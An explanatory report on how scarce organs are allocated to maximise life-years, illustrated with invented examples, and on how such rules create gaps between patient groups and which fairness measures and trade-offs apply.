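# Fairness Between Groups When Scarce Medical Resources Are Allocated to Save the Most Years of Life

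## Why organs are rationed and what it means to maximise life-years

A health system rations a treatment when it doesn't have enough for every patient who needs it and has to decide who goes without. Donated organs are always scarce, and ventilators and the first doses of a vaccine run short during a pandemic. Health authorities often use a formula to decide who comes first, and many of these formulas aim, wholly or partly, to save the most years of life. Such a formula can leave an ethnic minority, women, poorer patients or people of a certain age with less chance of treatment, even when nobody intends it. Transplantation has used formulas of this kind the longest.

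### The shortage

American surgeons performed a record 49,064 transplants in 2025, according to *U.S. surpasses 49,000 organ transplants while deceased organ donations dip* (2026) from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit contractor to the US transplant system. More than 100,000 people were still waiting for an organ, over 90,000 of them for a kidney. About 12 people on the US waiting list die each day.

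The list understates the need because it includes only patients whom a transplant centre has accepted. In *Organ Allocation and Transplantation*, the economists Ashlagi and Roth (2026) estimate that more than 500,000 Americans are on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Liver failure kills over 50,000 Americans a year, while surgeons performed 12,344 liver transplants in 2025.

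The UK's organ shortage is growing. The active waiting list rose from 6,260 on 31 March 2022 to 8,280 on 31 March 2026, while annual transplants rose only from 4,353 in 2021/22 to 4,602 in 2025/26, according to *Organ Donation and Transplantation Activity Data* (2026) from NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs across the UK. In August, NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) reported that 434 patients had died waiting in the previous year and another 899 had left the list because their health had deteriorated. Many of those 899 would have died soon afterwards, so counting only deaths on the list underestimates the harm caused by the shortage.

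The supply of organs is hard to raise. Only about 1% of American deaths leave the organs usable, and paying donors is illegal everywhere except Iran. British families agreed to donation in 57% of cases in 2025/26, down from 69% five years before. Allocation rules therefore divide a more or less fixed number of organs.

### From donor to recipient

A deceased kidney donor in the US almost certainly died in a hospital with a ventilator at hand, because organs spoil within minutes without oxygen. One of 55 regional non-profit organisations arranges the recovery of the organs and enters the donor's details in a national database.

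Transplant centres decide who can be considered for an organ long before one is allocated. A doctor refers a patient to a centre, where a team judges whether a transplant is suitable and, if so, adds the patient to the national list. Allocation formulas rank only the people on that list. In *Introduction To Patient Selection And Organ Allocation Policies*, a UK policy document, Zalewska (2015) describes two ways to run a list: accept everyone who might benefit, or accept only as many people as can reasonably expect an organ. UK patient groups strongly preferred the restricted list. A good deal of rationing therefore happens before any formula is applied, and it is uneven. In the US, whether and when a dialysis patient is referred is associated with whether the dialysis centre is run for profit.

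Next, software removes the patients who could not use this kidney. Blood groups must be compatible, and the patient must have no antibodies against the donor's HLA, the tissue-type proteins the immune system uses to tell its own cells from foreign ones. Body size also matters for hearts, lungs and livers.

The software then ranks the patients who remain. In the US this list is called a match run, and it is different for every donor and every organ (National Academies, *Realizing the Promise of Equity in the Organ Transplantation System*, 2022). The criteria also vary by organ. US liver patients move up as their risk of dying on the list rises, heart patients as they need more intensive treatment to stay alive, and kidney patients mainly as they wait longer, since dialysis can sustain most of them for years.

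Authorities choose these orderings and revise them. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that urgently ill children would get priority over adults for suitable adult hearts. Until then, adults had priority over children for any heart from a donor aged 16 or over, and urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). The agency expects a third more child heart transplants, though the supply of hearts has not changed.

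In the last step, the regional organisation sends provisional offers to centres for several patients at once, and each centre has an hour to respond. It then makes firm offers in ranked order. Surgeons decline most offers. In 2022 and 2023, US centres turned down about 38 million, counting one for each patient passed over. Among deceased donors whose kidneys surgeons transplanted in 2024, the median number of offers was 6 for the fifth with the highest predicted kidney quality and 181 for the 15 percent with the lowest. The organ deteriorates in the meantime. A kidney keeps for at most 24 to 36 hours and a heart for 4 to 6. To avoid waste, the UK has a fast track that starts once five centres have declined an organ. Every participating centre then has 45 minutes to respond, and the organ goes to the highest-ranked patient among those whose centres accept it.

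A patient with a high rank is offered an organ sooner, though doctors may refuse the offer. The ranking still matters a great deal. Before the UK had allocation algorithms, an organ went to the centre nearest the donor hospital, and the doctors there picked the patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* describes that process as neither equitable nor transparent.

### Need, utility and benefit

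According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, UK officials weighed three aims for ranking patients when they designed the current liver allocation scheme. Under *need*, the patient most likely to die soon goes first. Under *utility*, the patient who will live longest after the transplant goes first, and under *benefit*, the patient who gains the most extra life from it.

Three invented patients show that the sickest person may not be the one who would do best after surgery. Anna is very ill and would do only moderately well after surgery. Ben is fairly stable and would do very well. Carla is between them on both counts.

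| Patient | Years expected without a transplant | Years expected with it | Years gained | Place by need | Place by utility | Place by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 8 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each aim ranks a different person first. Ranking by need leaves out how short Anna's life after the transplant would be, and ranking by utility credits the transplant with eight years that Ben would have lived anyway.

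American writers use "utility" more loosely. A glossary reproduced by the Organ Donation Alliance defines it as making the best use of each organ and doing the most good for the most people, which could cover what the British call benefit. This report uses the narrower British sense from here on.

### The life-years formula

Benefit, added up over everyone who receives an organ, is the quantity that a life-years rule tries to make as large as possible:

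*Life-years gained = Σ (Wᵢ − Nᵢ)*

Here *i* runs over the transplanted patients, *Wᵢ* is patient *i*'s expected survival with the organ they receive, and *Nᵢ* is their expected survival without a transplant. Subtracting *Nᵢ* accounts for the time that patients who are passed over will still live. If the single organ goes to Anna, the three patients together can expect 5 + 8 + 2 = 15 years. The total is 18.5 years if it goes to Ben and 20.5 if it goes to Carla. Choosing the largest gain is the same as choosing the largest total expected survival.

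*N* is survival with no transplant at all, but a patient passed over today may get another organ next month, so subtracting *N* can overstate how much a patient gains from one offer. The designers of a score must also decide how many years to count. The lung score that the US introduced in 2005 covered one year, and the UK liver score covers five. A benefit score with a short horizon behaves a lot like a need score. Suppose each of the three patients lives exactly as long as the table shows, and only the first five years count. Anna still gains 4.5 years, Carla now gains 3, and Ben gains nothing because he would be alive at year five either way. The order becomes Anna, Carla, Ben, which is the order by need.

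### Predicting survival

Nobody can know *W* or *N* when an organ is offered, so the formula uses predictions. A survival model, fitted to the records of past patients, uses facts about a patient (age, diagnosis, blood tests) and sometimes about the donor to predict the probability that the patient is still alive at each later date. These probabilities form a curve, and the area under it is the expected survival. Suppose that with a transplant the probability falls in a straight line from 100% to 60% over five years. The average is 80%, so the area is 4 years. If without a transplant it falls to 20%, the average is 60% and the area is 3 years, so the predicted gain over the five years is one year.

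Survival after a transplant is hard to estimate because some records are incomplete. If a woman had her transplant three years ago and is alive today, her survival time is known only to be at least three years. Statisticians call such a record censored. Dropping censored records would leave too large a share of early deaths in the data, and treating today as her date of death would be worse. Survival models instead use the fact that she lived at least three years, which works well if the censored patients are otherwise like the rest.

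Patients who leave a waiting list differ from those who stay on it, because they mostly leave by getting a transplant and the allocation rule picks which ones. Where the sickest go first, the records contain little about how long they would have lived without an organ. The model therefore has to extrapolate *N*, survival without a transplant, for the patients where it matters most. No single patient's gain can be observed, because nobody both gets a transplant and goes without one. Long-term survival is also hard to estimate, since fifteen-year outcomes can only come from people who had surgery at least fifteen years ago, under older drugs.

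The usual test of a survival model is the C-index. Among all pairs of patients where the records show who died first, it is the share in which the model predicted a shorter life for the patient who died first. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

*Need*, measured by survival on the waiting list, is much easier to predict than survival after surgery. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a systematic review of US allocation scores, describes a check by Parker and colleagues of the lung score against outcomes for 11,539 candidates and 9,377 recipients between 2015 and 2019. The C-index was 0.85 for survival on the waiting list but only 0.58 for survival after the transplant, which means the score ordered about 58 of every hundred pairs of recipients correctly, when chance alone would order 50. A benefit ranking subtracts one of these predictions from the other,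 so the weaker prediction limits its reliability. The C-index also tests only the order of patients, and a model can rank them correctly while getting the number of years wrong. The lung score underestimated survival after the transplant by 10 days in low-risk patients and by 70 days in high-risk ones, a sizeable error when the score counts a single year.

Maximising life-years can still be worthwhile, because even a weak prediction can add years in total over thousands of transplants. But when two patients' scores are close, the difference may be only weak evidence that one would gain more years than the other.

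### Why maximise

The argument for counting life-years starts from impartiality. A year of life is worth as much to a poor person as to a rich one, and a rule that counts every year equally favours neither. Every organ could also go to someone else. Zalewska's policy document states that giving one patient a transplant "may deny another a life-saving procedure". Giving an organ to a patient who would benefit little therefore takes years of life from another patient who would benefit more.

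US surgeons transplanted 21,052 kidneys from deceased donors in 2025. If better allocation added just half a year (an illustrative figure) to the average number of life-years gained per transplant, those patients would gain about 10,500 more years in total. Grafts that last longer also help people further down the waiting list, because a patient whose graft fails often rejoins the list for another.

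There is an argument from self-interest too. Someone who does not yet know whether they will one day be Anna, Ben or Carla has reason to want the rule under which an average patient lives longest. I̶t̶ ̶

is weaker for people who already know something about themselves. A woman, or a member of an ethnic minority, may know that the rule tends to rank people like her lower, and she then has less reason to sign up to it.

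After 2006, Germany allocated livers by a score of urgency alone. The average score at transplant rose from 25 to 34 while survival after surgery fell, according to Englschalk, Eser and colleagues (2018) in *Benefit in liver transplantation*. They asked 502 people in Munich to weigh urgency against the prospect of success. Staff, students and other non-patients leaned towards success. Among patients, about a third chose an even balance and a quarter chose urgency, more than in the other groups. Of all respondents, 29% said that the prospect of success would affect their own willingness to donate, and most of those wanted their organs to go to patients with good prospects. Most of the sample were university staff and students, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

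Counting life-years is still only one principle among several. Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel, in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009), sorted the candidates into four families:

- treating people equally, by lottery or first come, first served;
- favouring the worst-off, who may be the sickest or the youngest;
- maximising total benefit, in lives or in life-years;
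- promoting or rewarding social usefulness, for instance by vaccinating nurses early or by giving past organ donors priority.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel held that no principle is enough alone. They argued that sickest-first leads doctors to treat people only once their prognosis has worsened, and that first come, first served favours those with the means to arrive early. They objected that adding up life-years ignores who gets them, so a year counts the same for someone who has already had many as for someone who would otherwise die having had few. They proposed combining several principles in a "complete lives" system that gives priority to younger people who have not yet had a full life. This system often agrees with a life-years rule, though for a different reason, and the two differ over a young patient with a poor prognosis.

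### The legal aims

US law does not require anyone to maximise life-years. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the country's allocation policies, works under a federal regulation called the Final Rule, whose purpose is "the most equitable and medically effective use of human organs" (Federal Register, 1999). The section on allocation (eCFR, *Allocation of organs*) obliges the network to seek the best use of donated organs, avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, and promote patients' access to transplantation. The network must rank candidates from most to least medically urgent, but an allowance for life-sustaining technology lets kidney policy depart from urgency. The network may consider where a candidate lives only as far as those other aims require.

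The regulation does mention life-years, in a list of statistics that the network must report so that officials can compare transplant programmes. Its stated equity goals are common standards for listing, ranking by urgency, wide geographic sharing and smaller differences between programmes. The section on allocation has no goal for race, sex or income. According to the Organ Donation Alliance's summary, an earlier statement of principles, which the network's board passed in 1994, called for equal consideration of medical utility and justice but gave no way to trade one against the other.

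The UK also aims for both benefit and fairness. Directions from 2005 require NHS Blood and Transplant to take into account the most effective use of organs, patients' safety and survival, and the equity of the system. Its later policy, NHS Blood and Transplant (2024), names equity, fairness, benefit and utility. These aims will often favour different patients, so there are good reasons to accept Neuberger's (2011) proposal that every allocation policy should state its intended outcome.

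Zalewska's document defines equity in allocation as an equal probability of receiving a graft for patients with similar clinical characteristics. Because the standard applies only to similar patients, it allows two patients with different blood groups or diagnoses to have very different chances. Where a blood group or diagnosis is more common in one ethnic group than in another, the two groups' chances will also differ.

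## How a life-years rule produces gaps between groups, and how the gaps are measured

A formula can leave out race, sex and income and still give one group far fewer organs than another. An invented example shows how.

Suppose ten organs are available for twenty patients, ten in group A and ten in group B. The patients in A would gain 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 3 years from a transplant. The patients in B would gain 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. Treating everyone who would gain at least 7 years saves the most years, and it gives organs to six patients in A and four in B. Together they gain 91 years. Giving five organs to each group would save at most 90.

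Now suppose that A's gains run from 8.0 to 8.9 years in steps of 0.1, and B's from 6.0 to 6.9. Every patient in A ranks above every patient in B, so A gets all ten organs and gains 84.5 years. Giving five organs to each group would save only 77 years.

A's average gain is two years higher than B's on both lists, but the lists differ in how much gains vary within each group. On the first, the *spread-out list*, gains range over nine years within each group, so many patients in B would gain more than many in A. On the second, the *bunched list*, they range over less than one year, so every patient in A would gain more than every patient in B. Dividing the gap between the averages by the standard deviation within the groups gives about 0.7 for the spread-out list and 7 for the bunched one.

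Weak survival models tend to turn a spread-out list into a bunched one, because they predict something close to the average for every patient. Suppose the model for the spread-out list could tell only which group each patient was in. It would predict 7.5 years for everyone in A and 5.5 for everyone in B. A would get all ten organs, and the patients would actually gain 75 years instead of 91. Real models do better than this, though perhaps not by much. In *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) trained a model of graft survival on 60,055 heart transplants and reached a C-index of 0.600, about as good as any other model for the task.

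### Where the gaps come from

Patients in one group sometimes gain less from a transplant than patients in another. Kaazempur-Mofrad and Dai (2026), in *A data envelopment analysis approach for assessing fairness in resource allocation*, studied American kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Black patients had the highest risk of rejecting the new kidney. A life-years formula ranks people by such differences whatever the cause, and the cause is often partly social. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, list reasons why even insured patients go without care, including distance, the demands of jobs and children, and distrust of doctors. Someone who has had poor care for decades may reach surgery in worse health and gain fewer years from it. Supporters of a life-years rule can answer that an organ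 doesn't repair earlier neglect, and that passing over a patient who would gain more also does harm. That is a fair point about any one organ, but it is weaker for a system that makes the same choice thousands of times, because patients from the same groups are repeatedly passed over.

A life-years rule can disadvantage a group for biological reasons even when its members would gain as much as anyone. Patients with blood group O can take a heart only from an O donor, while AB patients can take one from a donor of any blood group. If every heart goes to whoever would gain most from it today, some O hearts will go to AB patients who could have taken the next heart of another type. In a simulation of US heart allocation, Anagnostides and colleagues adjusted the rule for how easily each blood group would find a heart later, and the total years gained increased. Allocating one organ at a time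 can therefore both disadvantage hard-to-match patients and save fewer years overall. HLA types, whose frequencies differ between ethnic groups, raise a similar problem.

A model may also be less accurate for one group. Models of intensive-care deaths, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks have performed worse for poorer patients, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*. Suppose the model for the spread-out list underestimates every gain in B by 1.5 years. A now gets seven organs and B three, and the total falls to 90 years, because an A patient who would gain 6 years displaces a B patient who would gain 7. Correcting this error would help B and save more years.

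Or the model may be right about B on average but unable to tell B's patients apart, perhaps because it learned from few people like them. It then predicts 5.5 years for all ten. Seven A patients have higher predictions and get organs, and a lottery among B's patients decides who gets the remaining three. The B patient who would gain 10 years has a 30% chance, and the expected total drops to 79.5 years. With seventeen organs instead of ten, the same predictions would help B, since all ten of its patients would get one.

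Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in real data in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. They trained a model of depression risk on data from about 240,000 people in a national registry. Its ability to separate future cases from the rest, measured on a scale like the C-index, ranged from 0.6 to 0.75 across groups. People in the groups that the model predicted well tended to get more extreme scores, so they would have come earlier in the queue for help. Researchers have looked for such differences in transplantation by using survival models to choose between pairs of kidney recipients.

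### Predicting the wrong thing

Designers can also pick a bad target for the prediction. The best-documented case concerns a programme that gave patients with complex illnesses extra attention from dedicated nurses. The programme had few places, so a large US hospital used a commercial algorithm to score its patients. Anyone above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th. The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more to treat.

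Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015 with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

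The scores predicted costs accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. The scores therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only what each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less accurate at identifying high spenders, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% under the cost model. Doctors' discretion corrected little of the gap, since 19.2%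 of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that filled the same number of places at random among patients with similar scores.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than White patients. Changing the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

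The case also changed how people check such models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* has reviewers check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identifies the least biased target in the cost example using a sample of only 1,024 patients. Biased models could affect many decisions, since a health insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said it used algorithms in almost every part of its business. Even so, health systems have no agreed quantitative test that they run routinely on models in use.

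The 46.5% figure measures need by the number of chronic conditions, so it shows how far the programme fell short of its own aim of reaching the sickest patients. Selecting those patients may not do the most good, because the patient with the most conditions isn't always the one a nurse can help most.

Choosing a transplant score's time horizon also means choosing its target. A short horizon leaves out later years, which usually make up a larger share of a young patient's gain than of an old patient's. This has disadvantaged younger patients under the UK liver score.

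### Before and after the ranking

Waiting-list statistics can hide a gap between groups when referral and listing are unequal. If twenty people in group B needed an organ, but only ten were listed and four received one, the list would show a 40% chance of getting an organ, while the chance for everyone in B who needed one would be 20%. Differences in referral between dialysis centres suggest that such gaps are real.

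Unequal listing can also make a disadvantaged group look favoured. Suppose that centres on the spread-out list accept any patient from A but turn away B patients who would gain less than 6 years. Only five people from B are left on the list, and four of them (80%) get organs, compared with 60% of those from A. An official who saw only the list might conclude that the formula favours B and adjust it in A's favour. Comparisons between groups on a waiting list therefore need to account for how patients in each group came to be listed.

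Centres also refuse offers on their patients' behalf. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital analysed offers to more than 160,000 American transplant candidates between 2010 and 2020, according to MIT (2025). Among similar patients, the odds that a centre accepted an offer were lower for Black candidates than for White candidates, by 7% for livers and 20% for lungs. Centres were more likely to accept when the donor and candidate were of the same race.

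A difference of that size adds up over repeated offers. If a centre accepts 10% of offers for one patient, it accepts about 8.2% for a patient whose odds of acceptance are 20% lower. After ten offers, assuming each decision is independent, the first patient has a 65% chance of a transplant and the second 57%.

The study can't show why this happens. Hammaad Adam, one of its first authors, said that doctors may be responding to medical conditions that are missing from the data and more common among Black patients. Centres also differ a great deal in how much risk they accept, so part of the gap could come from where patients are listed. Refusals also reduce the total years of life saved. In the heart simulation by Anagnostides and colleagues, the system would have done considerably better if centres had refused fewer hearts.

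### Equal rates

Four of the usual measures compare who gets selected, or what a score means, in each group. In the formulas below, *S* = 1 means a patient receives an organ, and A and B are the groups.

**Demographic parity** requires that every group is selected at the same rate:

*P(S = 1 | A) = P(S = 1 | B)*

The rates are 60% and 40% on the spread-out list, and 100% and 0% on the bunched list. Exact equality is rarely necessary. *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand* (2019) allows groups' chances to differ by up to a set tolerance, written α. A tolerance of 0.2 would permit the 60–40 split.

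Critics reply that parity does not account for how much each person would benefit, and can hurt people in every group. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) use the example of diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for people whose risk is above 1.5%. In US survey data, 76% of White and 93% of Asian patients exceed that threshold. Screening 85% of each group would make both groups worse off, because doctors would have to test White patients with a risk of only 1% and skip Asian patients with a risk of just under 2.5%.

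Organs differ from screening because the supply is fixed. On the spread-out list, parity takes an organ from an A patient who would gain 7 years and gives it to a B patient who would gain 6, which loses one year overall but lets somebody in B live longer. On the bunched list, parity moves five organs and loses 1.5 years on each. A perverse way to reach parity on the spread-out list is to throw away two of A's organs so that each group gets four, which helps nobody in B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises this kind of levelling down, but supports keeping demographic parity for decisions where prejudice is likely and people disagree about what the right answer would have been.

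**Parity given equal need** compares only patients who are equally ill:

*P(S = 1 | need = n, A) = P(S = 1 | need = n, B)*

This is close to the UK definition of equity. Suppose that every patient with an odd-numbered gain on the spread-out list is urgent, meaning likely to die within months. Then three of A's five urgent patients get an organ, but only two of B's five do, and the same is true of the non-urgent patients, so the rule fails. But if "need" meant the number of years a patient would gain, the rule would pass, because everyone with a gain of 7 or more gets an organ and nobody else does. Whoever defines need can therefore decide whether the rule passes. A partial remedy is to fix the definition in advance and base it on something the formula doesn't use, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they checked a cost score against medical records.

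**Equalised odds** starts from what would truly have happened. Let *Y* = 1 for patients who would really gain at least five years, and *Y* = 0 for the rest:

*P(S = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(S = 1 | Y = y, B)*, for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

On the spread-out list, eight patients in group A would gain at least five years, and six of them (75%) get organs. In group B, six patients would gain that much, and four of them (67%) get organs. Nobody in either group who would gain less than five years gets an organ. So the rule fails the test even though every predicted gain was correct and the rule treated equal gains equally.

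Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. A group's error rates depend on how far its members are from the cut-off as well as on how the rule treats people near it. More of A's patients are far above the cut-off, so A's rate is higher. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that it is usually better to treat people with similar risks similarly, using the most accurate estimates available.

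A defender of equalised odds can say that it captures the chance of being passed over when a transplant would have helped, which patients have reason to care about. It is hard to apply in practice because registers can supply *Y* for deaths on the waiting list, or for graft failure among transplant recipients, but never for the years that one patient would have gained.

**Calibration within groups** is a test of the score itself. A given score should correspond to the same average outcome in every group, and ideally to the outcome it predicts:

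*E(true gain | score = s, A) = E(true gain | score = s, B) = s*

In the original example, the scores are calibrated because they equal the true gains, but they were not calibrated when the model underestimated B's gain by 1.5 years. Real models are miscalibrated in this way when they lack relevant facts. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that a diabetes model that didn't use race or ethnicity estimated a 1.15% risk for some Asian patients, when nearly 2% of such patients had the disease.

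Calibration is a weak guarantee, though. The model that predicted 5.5 years for everyone in B was perfectly calibrated, but it gave the B patient with the most to gain a 30% chance of an organ. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could use calibrated scores to discriminate on purpose in this way. If it scored loan applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, it would refuse reliable borrowers in poor areas. Calibration does ensure that a score of 7 means the same for everyone, and a single ranking makes little sense without that. Petersen and colleagues therefore ask for both similar calibration and a similar ability to tell patients apart in every group.

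They add that a model can pass both tests and still produce a very unequal selection. When true risk is distributed differently in different groups, ranking people by accurate scores will over-represent one group at some cut-offs. Their own standard is that each group's share of the people selected should match its share of the people who truly have the outcome.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

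When the groups' outcomes differ, a score can't be both calibrated and equally accurate about each kind of patient in both groups. The proofs grew out of an argument over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have a high-risk rating. Defenders of COMPAS answered, also correctly, that its scores were calibrated.

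Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group. People who turn out to have the outcome must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who turn out not to have it. The argument is short enough to give here. Suppose a score predicts the probability that a patient would gain at least five years, and let *p* be the share of a group who really would. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*. Now let *x* be the average score of those who would gain five years, and *y* the average score of those who wouldn't. The group average combines the two:

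*p = p·x + (1 − p)·y*, which rearranges to *p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x)*

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side of the equation is the same, so the left-hand side must be too. But in a large population with the proportions of the spread-out list, *p* is 80% in A and 60% in B, so the left-hand side is 4 for A and 1.5 for B. All three conditions can hold only if *p* is equal in the two groups or if prediction is perfect, in which case *x* is 1, *y* is 0 and the equation no longer restricts *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups are nearly alike or the predictions are nearly perfect. Predictions of survival after a transplant, with a C-index around 0.6, are far from perfect.

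Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. She used an identity that holds in any group:

*FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)*

*PPV* is the share of selected patients who would gain five years. Among patients who would gain five years, *FNR* is the share who aren't selected. Among patients who wouldn't, *FPR* is the share who are. Suppose each group has 300 patients, and the rule has a *PPV* of 90% and an *FNR* of 25% in both groups.

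| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would gain five years | 240 | 180 |
| Of these, selected | 180 | 135 |
| Would not gain five years | 60 | 120 |
| Of these, selected | 20 | 15 |
| Wrongly selected (*FPR*) | 33% | 12.5% |

Among patients who would gain little from an organ, those in group A are nearly three times as likely to get one as those in group B. No adjustment to the model can remove this difference while its predictions are imperfect and *PPV* and *FNR* are equal across the groups, because the difference follows from the number of patients in each group who would gain a lot, 240 in A and 180 in B.

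Petersen and colleagues note that these theorems apply only when both conditions concern the same thing, either the scores or the decisions, a limit that people sometimes overlook. Scores can be calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates, for instance if officials use a different cut-off for each group. On a waiting list, that would mean giving an organ to a B patient ahead of an A patient with a higher score. Officials would have to decide whether that is fair, because better modelling cannot settle the question.

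The theorems also do not settle which condition to give up. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that equal *PPV* matters more to the person making the decision and equal error rates more to the people applying. A surgeon wants a score to mean the same for every patient, while a patient wants to know the chance of being passed over by mistake. Both wishes are reasonable, so any allocation rule will be open to a valid complaint if the groups' outcomes differ.

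### Rates over time

Patients join a waiting list at different times, so registers often report **transplant and death rates per year waited**:

*Transplant rate = transplants in the group ÷ total years its patients spent waiting*

*Death rate = deaths on the list in the group ÷ total years its patients spent waiting*

Suppose group A's ten patients have waited a total of 20 years and group B's patients a total of 32, and two patients in each group have died waiting. Per hundred years waited, A has 30 transplants and 10 deaths, while B has 12.5 transplants and 6.25 deaths. Either rate alone would be misleading, because B gets fewer transplants but its patients also die less often while they wait, which may justify the difference.

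These rates require no prediction or guess about what would have happened otherwise, which is a great advantage. But they leave out people who never reached the list, and they miss deaths among patients whom a centre removed because they had become too ill. If officials have the records, they can partly correct this by counting such removals as deaths and by dividing by the number of people with organ failure instead of the number on the list.

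### Counting years for each group

The remaining measures count years instead of organs. The table shows the results for several ways of dividing the ten organs, with each group's share going to the patients in that group who gain the most.

| Organs to A and B | Total years | Years per listed patient, A | Years per listed patient, B | Share of maximum lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spread-out list* | | | | |
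| 6 and 4 | 91 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 90 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| 4 and 6 | 87 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.4% |
| *Bunched list* | | | | |
| 10 and 0 | 84.5 | 8.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 4 | 78.9 | 5.19 | 2.70 | 6.6% |
| 5 and 5 | 77.0 | 4.35 | 3.35 | 8.9% |
| 4 and 6 | 74.9 | 3.50 | 3.99 | 11.4% |

**Life-years per listed patient** divides the years that a group gains by the number of its members on the list:

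*Σ (Wᵢ − Nᵢ) over the group's transplanted patients ÷ the group's listed patients*

Comparing the years of life each group gains shows differences that a count of organs would miss, such as when a group gets its share of kidneys but loses them to rejection sooner. By this measure, a gap remains even when groups A and B each get five organs, because B's patients gain less from each one. Closing the gap would require giving B more organs than A, which would save fewer years in total. It is hard to say whether a group should get extra organs because organs help its members less, and many people who support equal access would not go that far.

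A group can do worse than another on access to treatment but better on outcome. In the kidney-exchange data of Kaazempur-Mofrad and Dai, Asian patients waited longer than others and their grafts did better, while White patients waited less and had a higher risk of losing the kidney to rejection. A rule could therefore look unfair to either group, depending on the measure. Kaazempur-Mofrad and Dai combine waiting time, kidney quality and graft life in a single efficiency score for each patient. This makes groups easier to compare, but the score alone doesn't show whether a low figure comes from a long wait or a bad outcome.

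**Max-min fairness** picks the policy under which the worst-off group does as well as possible:

*choose the policy π that makes min(U_A(π), U_B(π)) as large as possible*

Here *U* is a group's benefit. If benefit is measured in years per listed patient, max-min gives four organs to A and six to B on both lists. The highest possible minimum is 4.2 on the spread-out list and 3.50 on the bunched one. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) uses a version of max-min that divides each party's benefit by the most it could ever get. On the spread-out list, A would gain 75 years if all its patients received organs, and B would gain 55. Giving each group five organs achieves 67% of A's maximum and 73% of B's, and no other split has a higher minimum. This version also gives each group five organs on the bunched list, so A gets one more organ than under the per-patient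 version on both lists.

Max-min counts only the benefit to the worst-off, so it would take many years from A to add a few days to B. Its defenders can point out that the loss is often small, at 4.4% on the spread-out list. According to *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026), a max-min allocation comes close to the largest possible total under some restrictive assumptions. But that analysis assumes benefits vary at random between people. Where one group gains less from nearly every organ, as on the bunched list, there is much less room for a compromise with a small loss.

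**The price of fairness** puts a number on that cost:

*Price = (largest possible total − total under the fair rule) ÷ largest possible total*

Giving each group five organs has a price of fairness of 1.1% on the spread-out list and 8.9% on the bunched one. Cao and colleagues proved that the highest possible price rises as the parties' maximum benefits become more unequal, and peaks when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little. Proportional fairness, a popular compromise, chooses the split for which the product of the groups' benefits is largest, which is five organs each on both lists. Its price is at most 6.7% for two parties with equal maximums. The price on the bunched list can exceed that limit because the groups' maximums, 84.5 and 64.5 years, are unequal.

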